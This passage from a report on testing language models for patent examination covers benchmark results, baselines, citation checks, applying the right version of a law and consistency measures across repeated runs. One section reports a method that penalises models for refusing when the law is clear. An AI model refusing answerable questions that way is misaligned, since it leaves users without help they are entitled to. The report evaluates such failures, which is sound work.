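| Always "false" | 0.54 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had an accuracy of 0.55 when run on the researchers' own server. It answered "false" 78 per cent of the time, which explains its low recall. Always answering "false" would have scored 0.54, so the model's accuracy is no evidence of legal knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 favoured "true", and its F1 score of 0.67 was only slightly above the 0.63 from always giving that answer. Accuracy made Llama look better than it was, and F1 did the same for DeepSeek-V3, which is a good reason to report both metrics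 along with the scores for always answering "true" and always answering "false".

With 480 statements, chance alone gives o1's score a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, since errors on statements about the same scenario can be correlated. The score also varied by year, from 0.95 on the 2013 paper to 0.75 on the 2021 paper. Most set-ups received ten questions in one prompt while two received them one at a time, so small differences in the ranking are weak evidence that one set-up is better than another.

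Khera and colleagues conclude that no model could have passed in full, because none exceeded an average accuracy of 0.90. They give no source for that threshold, and the share of correct statements need not equal the examination mark. Suppose the EPO awards 5 marks for a question with all four statements right, 3 marks for three, 1 mark for two and nothing for fewer. If each statement has an independent 82 per cent chance of being right, o1 gets all four right 45 per cent of the time, three 40 per cent and two 13 per cent. Its expected mark is

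5 × 0.45 + 3 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.13 ≈ 3.6 out of 5,

or 72 per cent. An accuracy of 0.90 would earn 84 per cent. Whether either figure is a pass depends on the official marking scheme and pass mark, which a buyer should look up before repeating that a model would have passed or failed. The legal questions are also only half of the paper. The researchers left the other half, on analysing claims, out of the main comparison because some models could not handle the drawings and long claim sets.

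The assumption that errors are independent fits the one exam paper for which the study gives enough detail. On that paper, from 2024, o1 got 34 of 40 statements right, including every statement in five of the ten questions. Under the assumed marking scheme this would earn 38 marks out of 50, almost exactly the score expected from independent errors at that accuracy.

These models came out between December 2023 and January 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what an office could buy in December 2026. *IPBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), a broader test, has the same problem. It evaluated sixteen models on 10,374 questions about American and Chinese intellectual property, and the best scored 75.8 per cent.

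A patent office needs questions it has never published to test a newer model fairly, because the model's training data may include the old examination papers. The EPO publishes those papers with brief answers, and some of o1's explanations were so good that the patent professionals who graded them independently suspected that its training data had included the questions. The risk is greater for a newer model because the papers had been public for longer when it was trained.

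### Right answers for wrong reasons

Random guessing can substantially raise a model's score on a true-or-false test. A model that reliably judged 64 of every 100 statements correctly and answered the other 36 at random would score 0.82 on average, the same as o1, with an average of 18 of its 82 correct answers due to chance.

A mistaken rule can also produce a correct answer. Suppose a model must judge the statement that the rival's application, still unpublished on the engineer's priority date, makes her bicycle lamp obvious at the EPO. The statement is false because the EPO considers such an application only for novelty. A model that ignores unpublished applications would also answer "false". But if the rival's lamp had dimmed at a stop just as hers does, the same model would wrongly call her claim novel. Khera and colleagues report that o1 made this error in some answers, leaving unpublished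 European applications out of the novelty assessment. Claude 3 Opus explained the point correctly and cited the right articles, although its overall accuracy was only 0.67.

Patent professionals found errors in the models' explanations for papers from 2012, 2014 and 2017. They graded each explanation from 1 to 10, looking for completeness, clarity, consistent terminology and sound legal reasoning, without knowing which model had written it.

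They considered confusion between novelty and inventive step the gravest fault. Many models could reproduce both definitions but then classified a new combination of features from several documents as not novel, sometimes right after explaining the difference. In the lamp example, this mistake would turn the obviousness objection into a novelty objection that the law does not allow. When calculating deadlines, Claude 3 Opus allowed for weekends but overlooked Easter, although the question mentioned it. The locally run Llama model sometimes worked out the right deadline in its explanation and then gave the opposite answer.

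Khera and colleagues suggest that the confusion may begin in the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. In Google's Gemma 2, the similarity between "novel" and "inventive" was 0.73, slightly higher than that between "inventive" and "nonobvious", which mean the same thing in patent law. This is weak evidence at best, because related words usually have similar embeddings and a model can still separate them in later processing. The largest Llama model in the study applied the distinction correctly in several cases.

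For two models, the professionals' ratings correlated slightly negatively with the correctness of the answers (−0.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −0.16 for the locally run Llama). Both values are close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, so they do not show that the professionals preferred wrong answers. Llama was nearly guessing, so there was little reason to expect its better explanations to accompany its correct answers. The figure for Sonnet is more worrying because the model marked three-quarters of the statements correctly, yet the graders found its explanations very short, often incorrect and almost always without a rule. Across models, ratings and correctness agreed better, at least at the extremes. The professionals rated o1 highest and Gemma 2, which scored 0.54, lowest.

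Since a refusal must give reasons, a patent office should count how many answers are both correct and supported by adequate reasons. If a model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly but graders accept the reasoning in only 60 of those, an examiner can use 60 of its drafts unchanged. The other 22 correct answers may be more dangerous than the 18 wrong ones, because an examiner who checks only the conclusion will sign them.

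### Tests built from real applications

An exam question supplies all the relevant facts in a paragraph or two, whereas a patent examiner has to find them in long documents. Researchers have begun to build tests from patent offices' records to see whether models can find the relevant facts in such documents.

*PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used about 15,000 of some 18,000 collected appeals against American examiners' rejections. Models had to predict the outcome from the two sides' arguments, with the appeal board's own opinion removed. In *PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models drafted office actions, including the decision to allow or reject. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) introduced FiNE-Patents, in which a model compares one European claim with one earlier document and decides whether the claim is novel. PatEx-Gym, introduced in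 *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is the most realistic of the four tests. A model works as an agent, searching about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers before it drafts the first office action.

| Test | Material | Best accuracy | Score to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT-Bench | About 15,000 US appeals | 61% | 54% for always predicting that the rejection stands |
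| PatRe | 480 US patents with 1,075 office actions | 53% | 45% for always allowing |
| FiNE-Patents | 3,658 European claims, half of them novel | 71% | 75% for a classifier that never sees the earlier document |
| PatEx-Gym | 1,000 US applications | 88% | The share of these applications that examiners rejected |

In PILOT-Bench and PatRe, the best model beats a program that always gives the same answer by only seven or eight points. PILOT-Bench sorts appeals into 23 outcomes, and the most accurate model had a macro-F1 of about 0.17, so it did badly on most of the rarer outcomes. The models were much better at naming the legal grounds in dispute than at predicting the outcome, with F1 scores of about 0.8 for the grounds when Jang and colleagues pooled them all.

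This result is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because nobody has measured how well experienced attorneys would predict the same appeals from the same summaries. On close questions of obviousness, they might not do much better. The summaries may also be unreliable, since a language model extracted the two sides' arguments from the board's decisions and no person checked its work. PatRe contains only applications that ended in a patent, so it can show whether a model objects too much on the way to a grant, but not whether it recognizes an application that deserves a final refusal.

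FiNE-Patents shows how a model can do well on a novelty test by using clues that have nothing to do with novelty. Its "not novel" claims are original claims that an examiner rejected, and its "novel" claims are the versions that the EPO eventually granted. Applicants usually overcome a novelty objection by adding detail, so granted claims are longer and contain more words such as "wherein". Knappich and colleagues balanced the lengths of the two groups and deleted the reference numbers that applicants tend to add, but other differences remained. A small classifier trained on the claims alone still reached 75.2 per cent, without seeing the earlier document it would have needed to judge novelty.

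The best large language model scored 70.7 per cent, but it seems to have relied less on shortcuts. It still scored 67.5 per cent on 278 claims chosen because the classifier got them all wrong. A tester can run the simplest form of this control by submitting each claim without the prior art. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, scored 61.4 per cent with the prior art and 53.7 per cent without it, so the prior art added about eight points.

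**Leaning towards one answer.** The share of claims a model calls novel can depend heavily on how it works. In FiNE-Patents, a version of Qwen3-30B that answered without extended reasoning called 3 per cent of the claims novel. A reasoning version that examined each feature separately and then combined the results called 88 per cent novel. Their accuracies, 52 and 58 per cent, do not show that the first version would reject almost every claim and the second very few.

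In PatRe, the models leaned towards rejection and often invented conflicts with the prior art in applications that the patent office had allowed. Wang and colleagues report that the rate of invented objections was highest for eligibility, at 73 per cent, and that the models also missed 49 per cent of the real eligibility objections. For obviousness, the models missed only 8 per cent of the real objections, but the rate of invented objections was still 48 per cent. Giving the models the references that the examiner had considered did not reliably improve their decisions. With the references, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the correct sections of the statute more often, but its accuracy on the decision itself fell from 50 to 46 per cent.

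PatEx-Gym tests the newest models and reports by far the highest accuracy, but models may score well on it just by favouring rejection. Most first office actions in the United States reject at least one claim. If examiners had rejected 85 per cent of the applications in the test, a model that always rejected would score 85 per cent. The results look consistent with an effect like this, because the top score of 87.6 per cent went to Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that was otherwise well behind the leaders. Claude Opus 5 scored 87.0 per cent.

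The search results separate the two models much more clearly. Claude Opus 5's searches found 49 per cent of the documents that the examiners had cited, and it opened 36 per cent and relied on 32 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B relied on fewer than 20 per cent. These figures probably understate both models' performance, since a different document can sometimes prove the same point. If the examiner cited one hand torch with a motion sensor, another maker's torch with the same feature would be equally good evidence against the lamp. But when a model cites the wrong documents against an application that should be rejected, the applicant may defeat the rejection, and the examiner will have to search again.

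Accuracy cannot measure the quality of a whole draft, so most of these projects also use a second language model as a judge. In PatRe, with the references supplied, the judge gave GPT-5-mini's office actions nearly 8 out of 10 for clarity and style but only 3 for soundness. When the same model replied to an office action on the applicant's behalf, the judge gave it 8.7 for soundness.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), who work for PatSnap, a company that sells patent search software, got a very different result for replies to office actions in *PatentAgentBench*. They tested seven models from 2026 on 510 professional tasks, and the best combination of model and agent software averaged 38.4 out of 100. Only 40 of the tasks were replies to office actions. Most combinations produced no reply that reached the pass mark of 80, and the most successful passed 22.5 per cent of the time. With one type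 of agent software, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 86 for following the general requirements and 32 for understanding the case and choosing a strategy.

The difference in scores probably comes from the tests rather than from newer models being worse at arguing. PatentAgentBench requires amendments as well as arguments, and its judge used criteria that patent experts had reviewed, whereas PatRe's judge graded under general headings such as soundness and completeness. Both judges are language models. A patent office can use such a judge to compare two candidate models on the same files, provided that examiners regrade a sample, but a score of 8.7 on one test cannot be compared with a score of 32 on another.

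### Whether the cited sources support the answer

An examiner relies on documents that show what was already known and on legal texts that determine what that means for the application, and models make mistakes with both.

PatentAgentBench includes 30 claim charts, which match each feature of a claim to a passage in an earlier document. The models were better at listing the features than at matching them. On the same cases, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 17 points lower at matching and Claude Opus 5 scored 18.5 points lower. Knappich and colleagues test the matching in more detail by comparing the passages a model chose for each feature with those a European examiner cited. The best F1 score was 0.21. An examiner does not cite every passage that discloses a feature, so some passages counted as errors do disclose it. Giving partial credit to passages worded similarly to the cited ones raised the score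 to 0.44.

Finding the right passage is not enough for a correct conclusion. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on novelty was 61.6 per cent when it was given the passages that the examiner had cited, against 61.5 per cent with the passages it had found itself. A tester therefore has to grade the citation and the conclusion separately.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that testers should check a model's use of legal sources for more than invented citations. Their example is a person who has lost a case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model might say yes and cite the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and deals with appeal deadlines, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A program that checks only whether citations exist would pass this wrong answer.

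One proposal is to check every legal statement that could change what the reader does. The checker would confirm that the source exists, supports the statement, applies to the case, was in force at the relevant date, and has the authority that the answer attributes to it.

| Check | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The draft cites an appeal decision that no board issued |
| It supports the statement | The draft cites the torch patent as proof that dimming is safe at a road junction |
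| It applies to the case | The EPO draft uses the rival's secret application to show obviousness, which only US law allows |
| It was in force at the relevant date | The draft applies a time limit that the EPO has since abolished |
| It has the authority claimed for it | The draft presents a law firm's article as a binding rule |

Sources often support a point only to a degree. Taranukhin and Shwartz distinguish sources that state the point directly, sources that support it by inference and sources that support only a narrower point. The last kind is easy to miss because the reader sees a real rule on the right subject. They tried their labels on 18 short answers they had written themselves to six questions, so the exercise shows how a tester would apply the labels but doesn't estimate how often models fail.

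Their method also penalises a model that refuses to answer when the law is clear, and a patent office should likewise penalise missing citations. In the examination study, DeepSeek-R1 seldom cited a rule but was mostly right when it did, while the locally run Llama model sometimes produced long lists of references, most of them invented or incorrect. If a tester counts only the share of citations that are correct, a model can score perfectly by citing one article correctly and leaving every other statement unsupported. The fairer measure is the share of *statements needing a source* that have an adequate one.

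Testing answers and reasons takes expert time. A second language model can pull out the statements and look up the sources, but Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges tend to fail in the same ways as the models they assess. They recommend that a legal expert confirm the labels wherever an error would be serious. In patent examination, that would include any statement about a deadline and any passage that a refusal depends on.

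### Whether the model applied the law of the right date

The largest test of whether models choose the right version of a law comes from outside patent law. China replaced several older statutes with a Civil Code in 2021, but courts kept deciding disputes about earlier events under the old statutes. For *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old law and half under the new. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's demands from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. A model earned credit for a provision only if it also chose the right version.

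All nine models scored above 70 per cent when the new law applied and below 25 per cent when the old law did. In 69 to 94 per cent of their errors, depending on the model, they applied the new Code to a case that the old law governed.

The models mostly answered questions about the law correctly. They identified whether a provision came from the Code or from an older statute at least 88 per cent of the time, and scored over 80 per cent on the rules for choosing between the two, though on only sixteen questions. They failed when they had to apply the law to the facts of a case. An office should therefore be wary of tests that cover only knowledge of the law. IPBench has 500 questions on legal change, including one on how a US rule on priority differed between 2015 and 2022. A good score on those would not show that a model picks the right version of the law for a particular application.

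More reasoning effort did not reliably improve scores on old-law cases. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 2 to 24 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 3 per cent at every setting. Hints about the law's temporal rules helped more. Even a weak hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from around 14 to around 50 per cent. An office can easily add such a hint to every prompt, but an examiner would still need to check the date if the model fails half the time.

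Patent examination differs greatly from Chinese contract and property disputes, so the percentages may not carry over, but the method does. A tester can write pairs of cases that differ only in a date that determines which law applies. Suppose a US applicant completed an invention in September 2012 and kept it secret, and a stranger independently published an article on the same idea that December. If the applicant filed on 15 March 2013, the old definition of prior art applies, and proof of the earlier invention can remove the article from the prior art. If the applicant filed one day later, the new definition applies and the article counts as prior art. A model that always uses the new law gets one case in each pair right, so the tester should give credit only when both answers are correct.

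Few applications filed today depend on the pre-2013 law, but the same test will be useful whenever the law changes again. A model trained before such a change will have seen only the old rule, so it may make the opposite error and apply the old rule to applications governed by the new one.

The official answers to old examination papers reflect the law of their year. The 2012 and 2013 pre-examinations, for example, fell within the four years when the EPO applied special time limits to divisional applications. A model that applied today's rules to a question on those limits would lose the mark, even though its answer would be correct for an application filed now. Before reusing such a paper, the tester should state its date in the prompt or have an expert update the answers.

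## Measuring whether repeated questions get the same answer

Suppose two models each score 85 per cent on a test of 100 true-or-false questions about patent law. The steady model always gets the same 85 questions right and the other 15 wrong. The erratic model has an 85 per cent chance of getting any question right on each run. A tester can distinguish them by running the test five times and measuring the all-runs-correct rate, which is the share of questions a model gets right on every run. This rate is 85 per cent for the steady model and 0.85⁵, or 44 per cent, for the erratic model.

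A patent office that asks each question once will get about 15 wrong answers in 100 from either model. With the steady model, testing can show in advance which kinds of question go wrong, and the office can leave those to examiners. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI agents in general. With the erratic model, which applicants get wrong answers is a matter of chance. Repeating a question will usually expose the erratic model's errors, but not the steady model's, because the steady model gives the same wrong answer each time.

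Accuracy is a poor guide to how consistently real models answer. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-instruct a set of general-knowledge questions ten times each. When they raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, its accuracy fell only from 64.5 to 61.6 per cent, but the share of questions on which it gave the same answer at least nine times fell from 79 to 50 per cent.

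### The examination study's stability score

Khera and colleagues, whose accuracy results on the European examination appear above, also proposed a score for stability. They call it an output reliability metric, and it measures mode agreement. A tester works it out in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at a fixed temperature.
2. Find the most common answer and the share of runs that gave it.
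3. Average that share over all the questions.
4. Estimate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the answers already collected and seeing how much the score varies between them.

If a model puts the deadline for the bicycle lamp on Monday in four runs and on Saturday in one, the question scores 0.8. Calculating the score doesn't require reference answers, so a tester can also use it for questions about obviousness, which may not have any.

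At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 1.0. At 0.5, two small models scored lower, Llama 3.1 8B at 0.88 and Mistral 7B at 0.87. Khera and colleagues suggest that a score below about 0.8 may mean a model varies too much for critical uses. They recommend using the score alongside accuracy and F1.

The proposal is sensible, but the experiment behind these numbers is very small. The researchers used only one examination question, picked at random, with four true-or-false statements. Step 3 therefore averaged over only those four statements. They list temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 in the methods section, but discuss 0.5 and values up to 0.1 in the results. They do not state how many times they repeated the question. The study's accuracy and stability figures can't reliably be paired, because the four models tested for stability did not include OpenAI's o1,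 the most accurate model in the study, and the main accuracy results come from runs at a temperature of 1.

Bootstrapping cannot make up for the missing questions. It estimates how the score might change with another set of runs on the same question, but a second question might behave differently. It can also inflate the score if a tester reports the average across bootstrap samples instead of the score from the actual runs. Suppose five runs give five different answers, for a score of 0.20. Random samples of five from those answers, with repeats allowed, nearly always contain a duplicate, so their average score is 0.46.

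**What counts as one answer.** Khera and colleagues list five patterns of answers that came back at a temperature of 0.5: TFFF, TFTF, FFTF, FTTF and FTFF, where T is true and F is false. They do not say how often each occurred. If each occurred once, the answers to each of the first three statements split three to two, and every run marked the fourth statement false. Mode agreement by statement is

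(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.70.

But no two of the patterns are the same, so mode agreement by whole answer is only 0.20.

There could be a similar gap behind the published 0.88. A model that produced all five patterns and still scored 0.88 by statement must have had at least twelve runs. With exactly twelve, eight would give the same pattern, and the score by whole answer would be 0.67.

Scoring by statement is reasonable for an exam in which each statement is a separate legal question. In a patent file, the decision usually depends on several findings together, such as the priority date, what the torch patent discloses and whether the combination was obvious. A tester should score whatever the examiner will act on and state which unit was scored.

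### What a score of 0.8 means

Mode agreement has a high minimum when there are few possible answers. The most even split of five answers to a true-or-false question is three to two, so the score is always at least 0.6. A program that tosses a coin for each answer averages 0.69 over five runs and 0.59 over twenty. Its answers are equally random in both tests, but lopsided splits are less likely over more runs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives its minimum as one divided by the number of runs, which is correct only if there are at least as many possible answers as runs.

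A threshold of 0.8 therefore allows a lot of instability on true-or-false questions. Over five runs, a model could choose between true and false at random, with equal odds, on 63 of every 100 questions, give the same answer every time on the rest, and still average 0.80. A model with a one-in-five chance of giving its less common answer on every question would average 0.81, and any two of its runs would disagree on 32 per cent of the questions.

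An agreement threshold of 0.8 is stricter for questions with many possible answers than for questions with few, because chance produces much less agreement when there are many. The two kinds of question therefore need different thresholds. A supplier's score of 0.9 means little unless the supplier also states how many runs it used and how many answers were possible.

### Other measures of stability

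The table compares several measures on a large true-or-false test in which half the statements are true. Each figure is a model's expected average over five runs.

| | Steady model | Erratic model | Coin-tosser | Always "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Mode agreement | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise agreement | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chance-corrected agreement (alpha) | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0 | undefined |
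| All-runs-correct rate | 85% | 44% | 3% | 50% |
| Outcome score | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

**Pairwise agreement** is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. Five runs make ten pairs, so if the answers split four to one, six pairs match and the score is 0.6. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this measure to formulas written by models, and notes that Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, includes the same calculation. Random guessing between two equally likely answers averages 0.5 regardless of the number of runs, so tests with different numbers of runs can be compared. For an applicant, the score is the chance that a second run would have agreed with the first. However, as with mode agreement, a model that answers "true" to every question gets a perfect score.

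**Chance-corrected agreement** deals with that problem. Krippendorff's alpha is

1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

where the expected figure comes from how often each answer occurs in the whole test. It can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model examines 100 claims five times each. It rejects 97 of them on every run, and rejects the other three on four runs out of five. Pairwise agreement is 0.988, but alpha is about zero, because so few "allow" answers would hardly ever disagree with the rest even if the model scattered them at random. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) ran into this problem with questions about nuclear proliferation. Every model gave five identical answers to at least 97 per cent of them, and some still had low alphas. First office actions in the United States are mostly rejections, so an office should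 expect the same effect and report pairwise agreement beside alpha.

**The all-runs-correct rate** measures stability and correctness together. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it as pass^k, where k is the number of runs that must all succeed. The rate falls as k rises, so a figure can't be interpreted without its k. When a tester has more than k runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no error. If eight of ten runs are right, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no error, or 22 per cent. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power instead gives 33 per cent. This shortcut can in effect count the same successful run several times, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that it overestimates the rate on average.

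The calculation also has to be done for each question before averaging. Raising the steady model's overall accuracy to the fifth power would give 44 per cent, but its real rate is 85 per cent. A low rate on its own does not show whether a model is unstable or just often wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues use an outcome score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that get a question right. They wanted to separate consistency from ability, so the score is 1 if the model is always right or always wrong, and 0 if it is right half the time. Because the score records only right or wrong, a model that wrongly put the lamp's deadline on Saturday, then Sunday, then Tuesday would count as perfectly consistent. A model with an even chance of being right on each run would still score 0.20 on average over five runs and 0.05 over twenty.

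Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, suggest using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs. It is 1 for the steady model and 0 for the erratic one, which is equally likely to be right on every question. But a model with a 99 per cent chance of being right on every question would also get 0, so someone who looked only at the correlation could easily reject an excellent model. They recommend reporting it together with accuracy and the variation within questions.

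The all-runs-correct rate is the most useful of these measures for questions with settled answers, because the office needs answers that are both right and repeatable. Questions of judgement have no dependable reference answer to score against, and for these pairwise agreement is the easiest measure to interpret.

### How many runs a test needs

If a model gives the wrong deadline in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that five runs all give the right one is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so a test of five runs will often show no inconsistency. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates. All of these figures assume that the runs are independent.

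| How often the answer changes | Chance that 5 runs miss it | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 299 |

Five runs of a single question are too few to rule out coin-tossing, since a coin gives five identical results one time in sixteen. Standard formulas can hide this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu note that the usual estimate of the margin of error is zero when all the runs succeed, although the true success rate may well be below 100 per cent.

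A rule that allows an occasional different answer is even more lenient. Pinhanez and colleagues call a model "sure" of a question if at least nine of ten runs agree, a rule they chose to represent a model that is right 99 per cent of the time. Such a model would nearly always pass, but one that changes its answer in a tenth of its runs would also pass on 74 per cent of questions, and one that changes it in a fifth would pass on 38 per cent.

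Five runs per question are much more useful for estimating a model's average consistency than for showing that any one question is safe to rely on. If a model changes its answer 5 per cent of the time on each of 200 questions, about 45 of the questions will show mixed answers within five runs. The tester will certainly notice this, but cannot conclude that the other 155 get consistent answers, because the model is just as likely to change its answer on those.

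*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, used 50 runs per question, where most earlier studies had used five or fewer. It found that runs beyond about 20 brought diminishing improvements to the combined verdict. An office worried about a rare but serious mistake, such as a wrong deadline, would need more runs.

Each run in a stability test must also generate a new answer. Commercial services may store answers and return them when the same question arrives again, which is one reason Pinhanez and colleagues tested only open models. A supplier should confirm that no such cache was active during the test, because otherwise 59 runs may return copies of a single answer.

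### Why extra runs do not replace extra questions

Twenty runs on each of twenty questions produce 400 answers but cover only twenty questions. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test of this size in which the average success rate was 48 per cent. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, was 7.3 percentage points. When they treated the 400 answers as if each came from a different question, they got 2.5 points. A tester who made that mistake would report a margin of error about a third of its proper size.

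Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula behind this. For n questions with K runs each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(variation between questions + variation between runs ÷ K) ÷ n.

More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the questions. Going from one run to two reduces the variance by a third, and no number of further runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. On the same assumption, a budget of 400 runs gives these results:

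| Questions × runs | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 2.5 points |
| 200 × 2 | 2.9 points |
| 80 × 5 | 3.8 points |
| 20 × 20 | 6.8 points |

Asking 400 questions once each gives the most precise accuracy figure but no information about stability. Asking 200 questions twice reduces precision by only 0.4 of a point and lets the office estimate pairwise agreement. The office can then set aside many additional runs for the few questions where a rare error would do the most damage.

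Questions about the same file or examination scenario provide less information than independent ones. When Miller accounted for this kind of grouping in a reading test with many questions on each passage, the standard error tripled. Ten questions about the lamp would mostly show how a model handles that one application.

Repeating a question in the same words also doesn't show how much the answers vary between prompts or between models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a coefficient of consistency between runs was 0.93, while a broader coefficient that also counted differences between prompts and between models as error was 0.74. Adding runs hardly improved the broader coefficient, but using more prompts and models did.

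### Comparing written answers

Two drafts of an office action will almost never match word for word, but the differences may not matter. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent et al., 2024) therefore reports two agreement rates, one for the raw text and one for the answer extracted from it. The second is the relevant one for a patent office. Because an office action contains more than one answer, a tester can extract and compare its conclusion, legal grounds and passages from the prior art separately.

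Suppose a model examines the engineer's original claim for the lamp three times.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Reject | Reject | Reject | 1.00 |
| Grounds | Obvious, unclear | Obvious | Not novel, unclear | 0.28 |
| Documents cited | Catalogue, torch patent | Catalogue, torch patent | Rival's application | 0.33 |

For the grounds and documents, agreement between two runs is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. Runs 1 and 2 share one ground out of two, runs 1 and 3 share one out of three, and runs 2 and 3 share none, so the average agreement is 0.28. All three runs reach the same conclusion, so a test that compared only conclusions would miss these differences. They matter because the engineer would have to argue about different documents depending on which draft she received, and the third draft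 is legally wrong because the rival's lamp never dims.

In PatEx-Gym, Wang and colleagues grade the decision, the statutory grounds and the references separately. A tester could use the same scheme to compare two drafts with each other instead of with an examiner's. A general measure of text similarity would be a poor substitute, because in PatRe, Wang and colleagues found that drafts with much the same wording as the real office action did not necessarily reach the right decision.

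The mismatch between good reasoning and right answers in the patent examination study also appears in human rights law. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people graded 60 model answers on human rights cases. Answers with more comprehensive reasoning were hardly more likely to predict the court's decision (correlation 0.08), though a sample of 60 is small enough to miss a modest correlation.

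Before comparing drafts, the tester must decide what counts as the same item. If two passages in the torch patent describe the same sensor, a draft that cites one agrees in substance with a draft that cites the other. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests how well a model extracts legal issues from Italian tax judgments, has a workable procedure. Legal annotators first decide whether each issue the model extracted matches one on their own list. They assess the citations only for issues that match, so a missing issue does not count against the model twice.

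The averaging method also affects the result. The model found 70 per cent of the issues identified by one of those annotators when the researchers pooled all the judgments, and 86 per cent when they calculated a percentage for each judgment and averaged those. Pooling gives more weight to judgments with many issues. An office that wants to know what a typical applicant will experience should average by file and examine its most complicated files separately.

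### Perfect stability and stable error

A model can score 1.0 for stability and be wrong every time, and the threshold of 0.8 does not prevent this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports the problem on graduate-level science questions with four options each. Fifty-three course participants submitted 50 runs of each question assigned to them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, reached mode agreement of at least 0.8 in 77 per cent of the results, and in 48 per cent of those its most common answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less stable, averaging 0.82 against 0.89, but its most common answer was right slightly more often, at 52 per cent against 48. Choosing between the two on stability alone would have favoured GPT-4.1, which was no more accurate and made more stable errors.

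Ding still found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in every comparison, though it was weak for GPT-4.1. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three small models also gave consistent but wrong answers to questions about company finances. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three, at 70 per cent, but it also had the highest share of answers that were wrong and identical in all eight repeats, at 19 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 60 per cent of the time, though just 5 per cent of its answers were wrong on every repeat.

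Lowering the temperature can improve the stability score while making stable wrong answers more common. By the nine-in-ten rule of Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-instruct gave stable wrong answers to 7 per cent of questions at a temperature of 1.0 and 22 per cent at 0.3. At a lower temperature, a model can always get a question wrong that it previously got right in 40 per cent of runs. Miller advises testers not to lower the temperature merely to reduce noise. They should test at the temperature the office will use.

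Extended reasoning may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares almost 75,000 answers from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. If a supplier's newer model answers repeated questions more consistently than its predecessor, part of the gain may come from more uniform errors.

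For questions with reference answers, a tester can avoid being misled by reporting the shares of questions that a model gets right every time, wrong every time, and right only some of the time, instead of a single score. Over five runs, the steady model gets 85 per cent of questions right every time and the other 15 per cent wrong in the same way every time. The erratic model gets 44 per cent right every time, practically none wrong every time, and 56 per cent right only some of the time. Repeating questions could therefore help an examiner with the erratic model but would be useless with the steady one.

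## How stable models are on legal questions, and what causes the variation

Real models fall between the steady model and the erratic one. Consistency depends at least as much on the type of question as on the model. A model can be almost perfectly consistent on a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge but give a different answer every few runs when it analyses a case.

### Questions on which judges disagreed

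Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, chose hard questions by collecting 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to shorten each decision to five paragraphs, three on the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. o1 also changed the names so that a model could not simply recall the real case. They then asked each of three models which party should win, repeating every question 20 times in identical words and at a temperature of 0.

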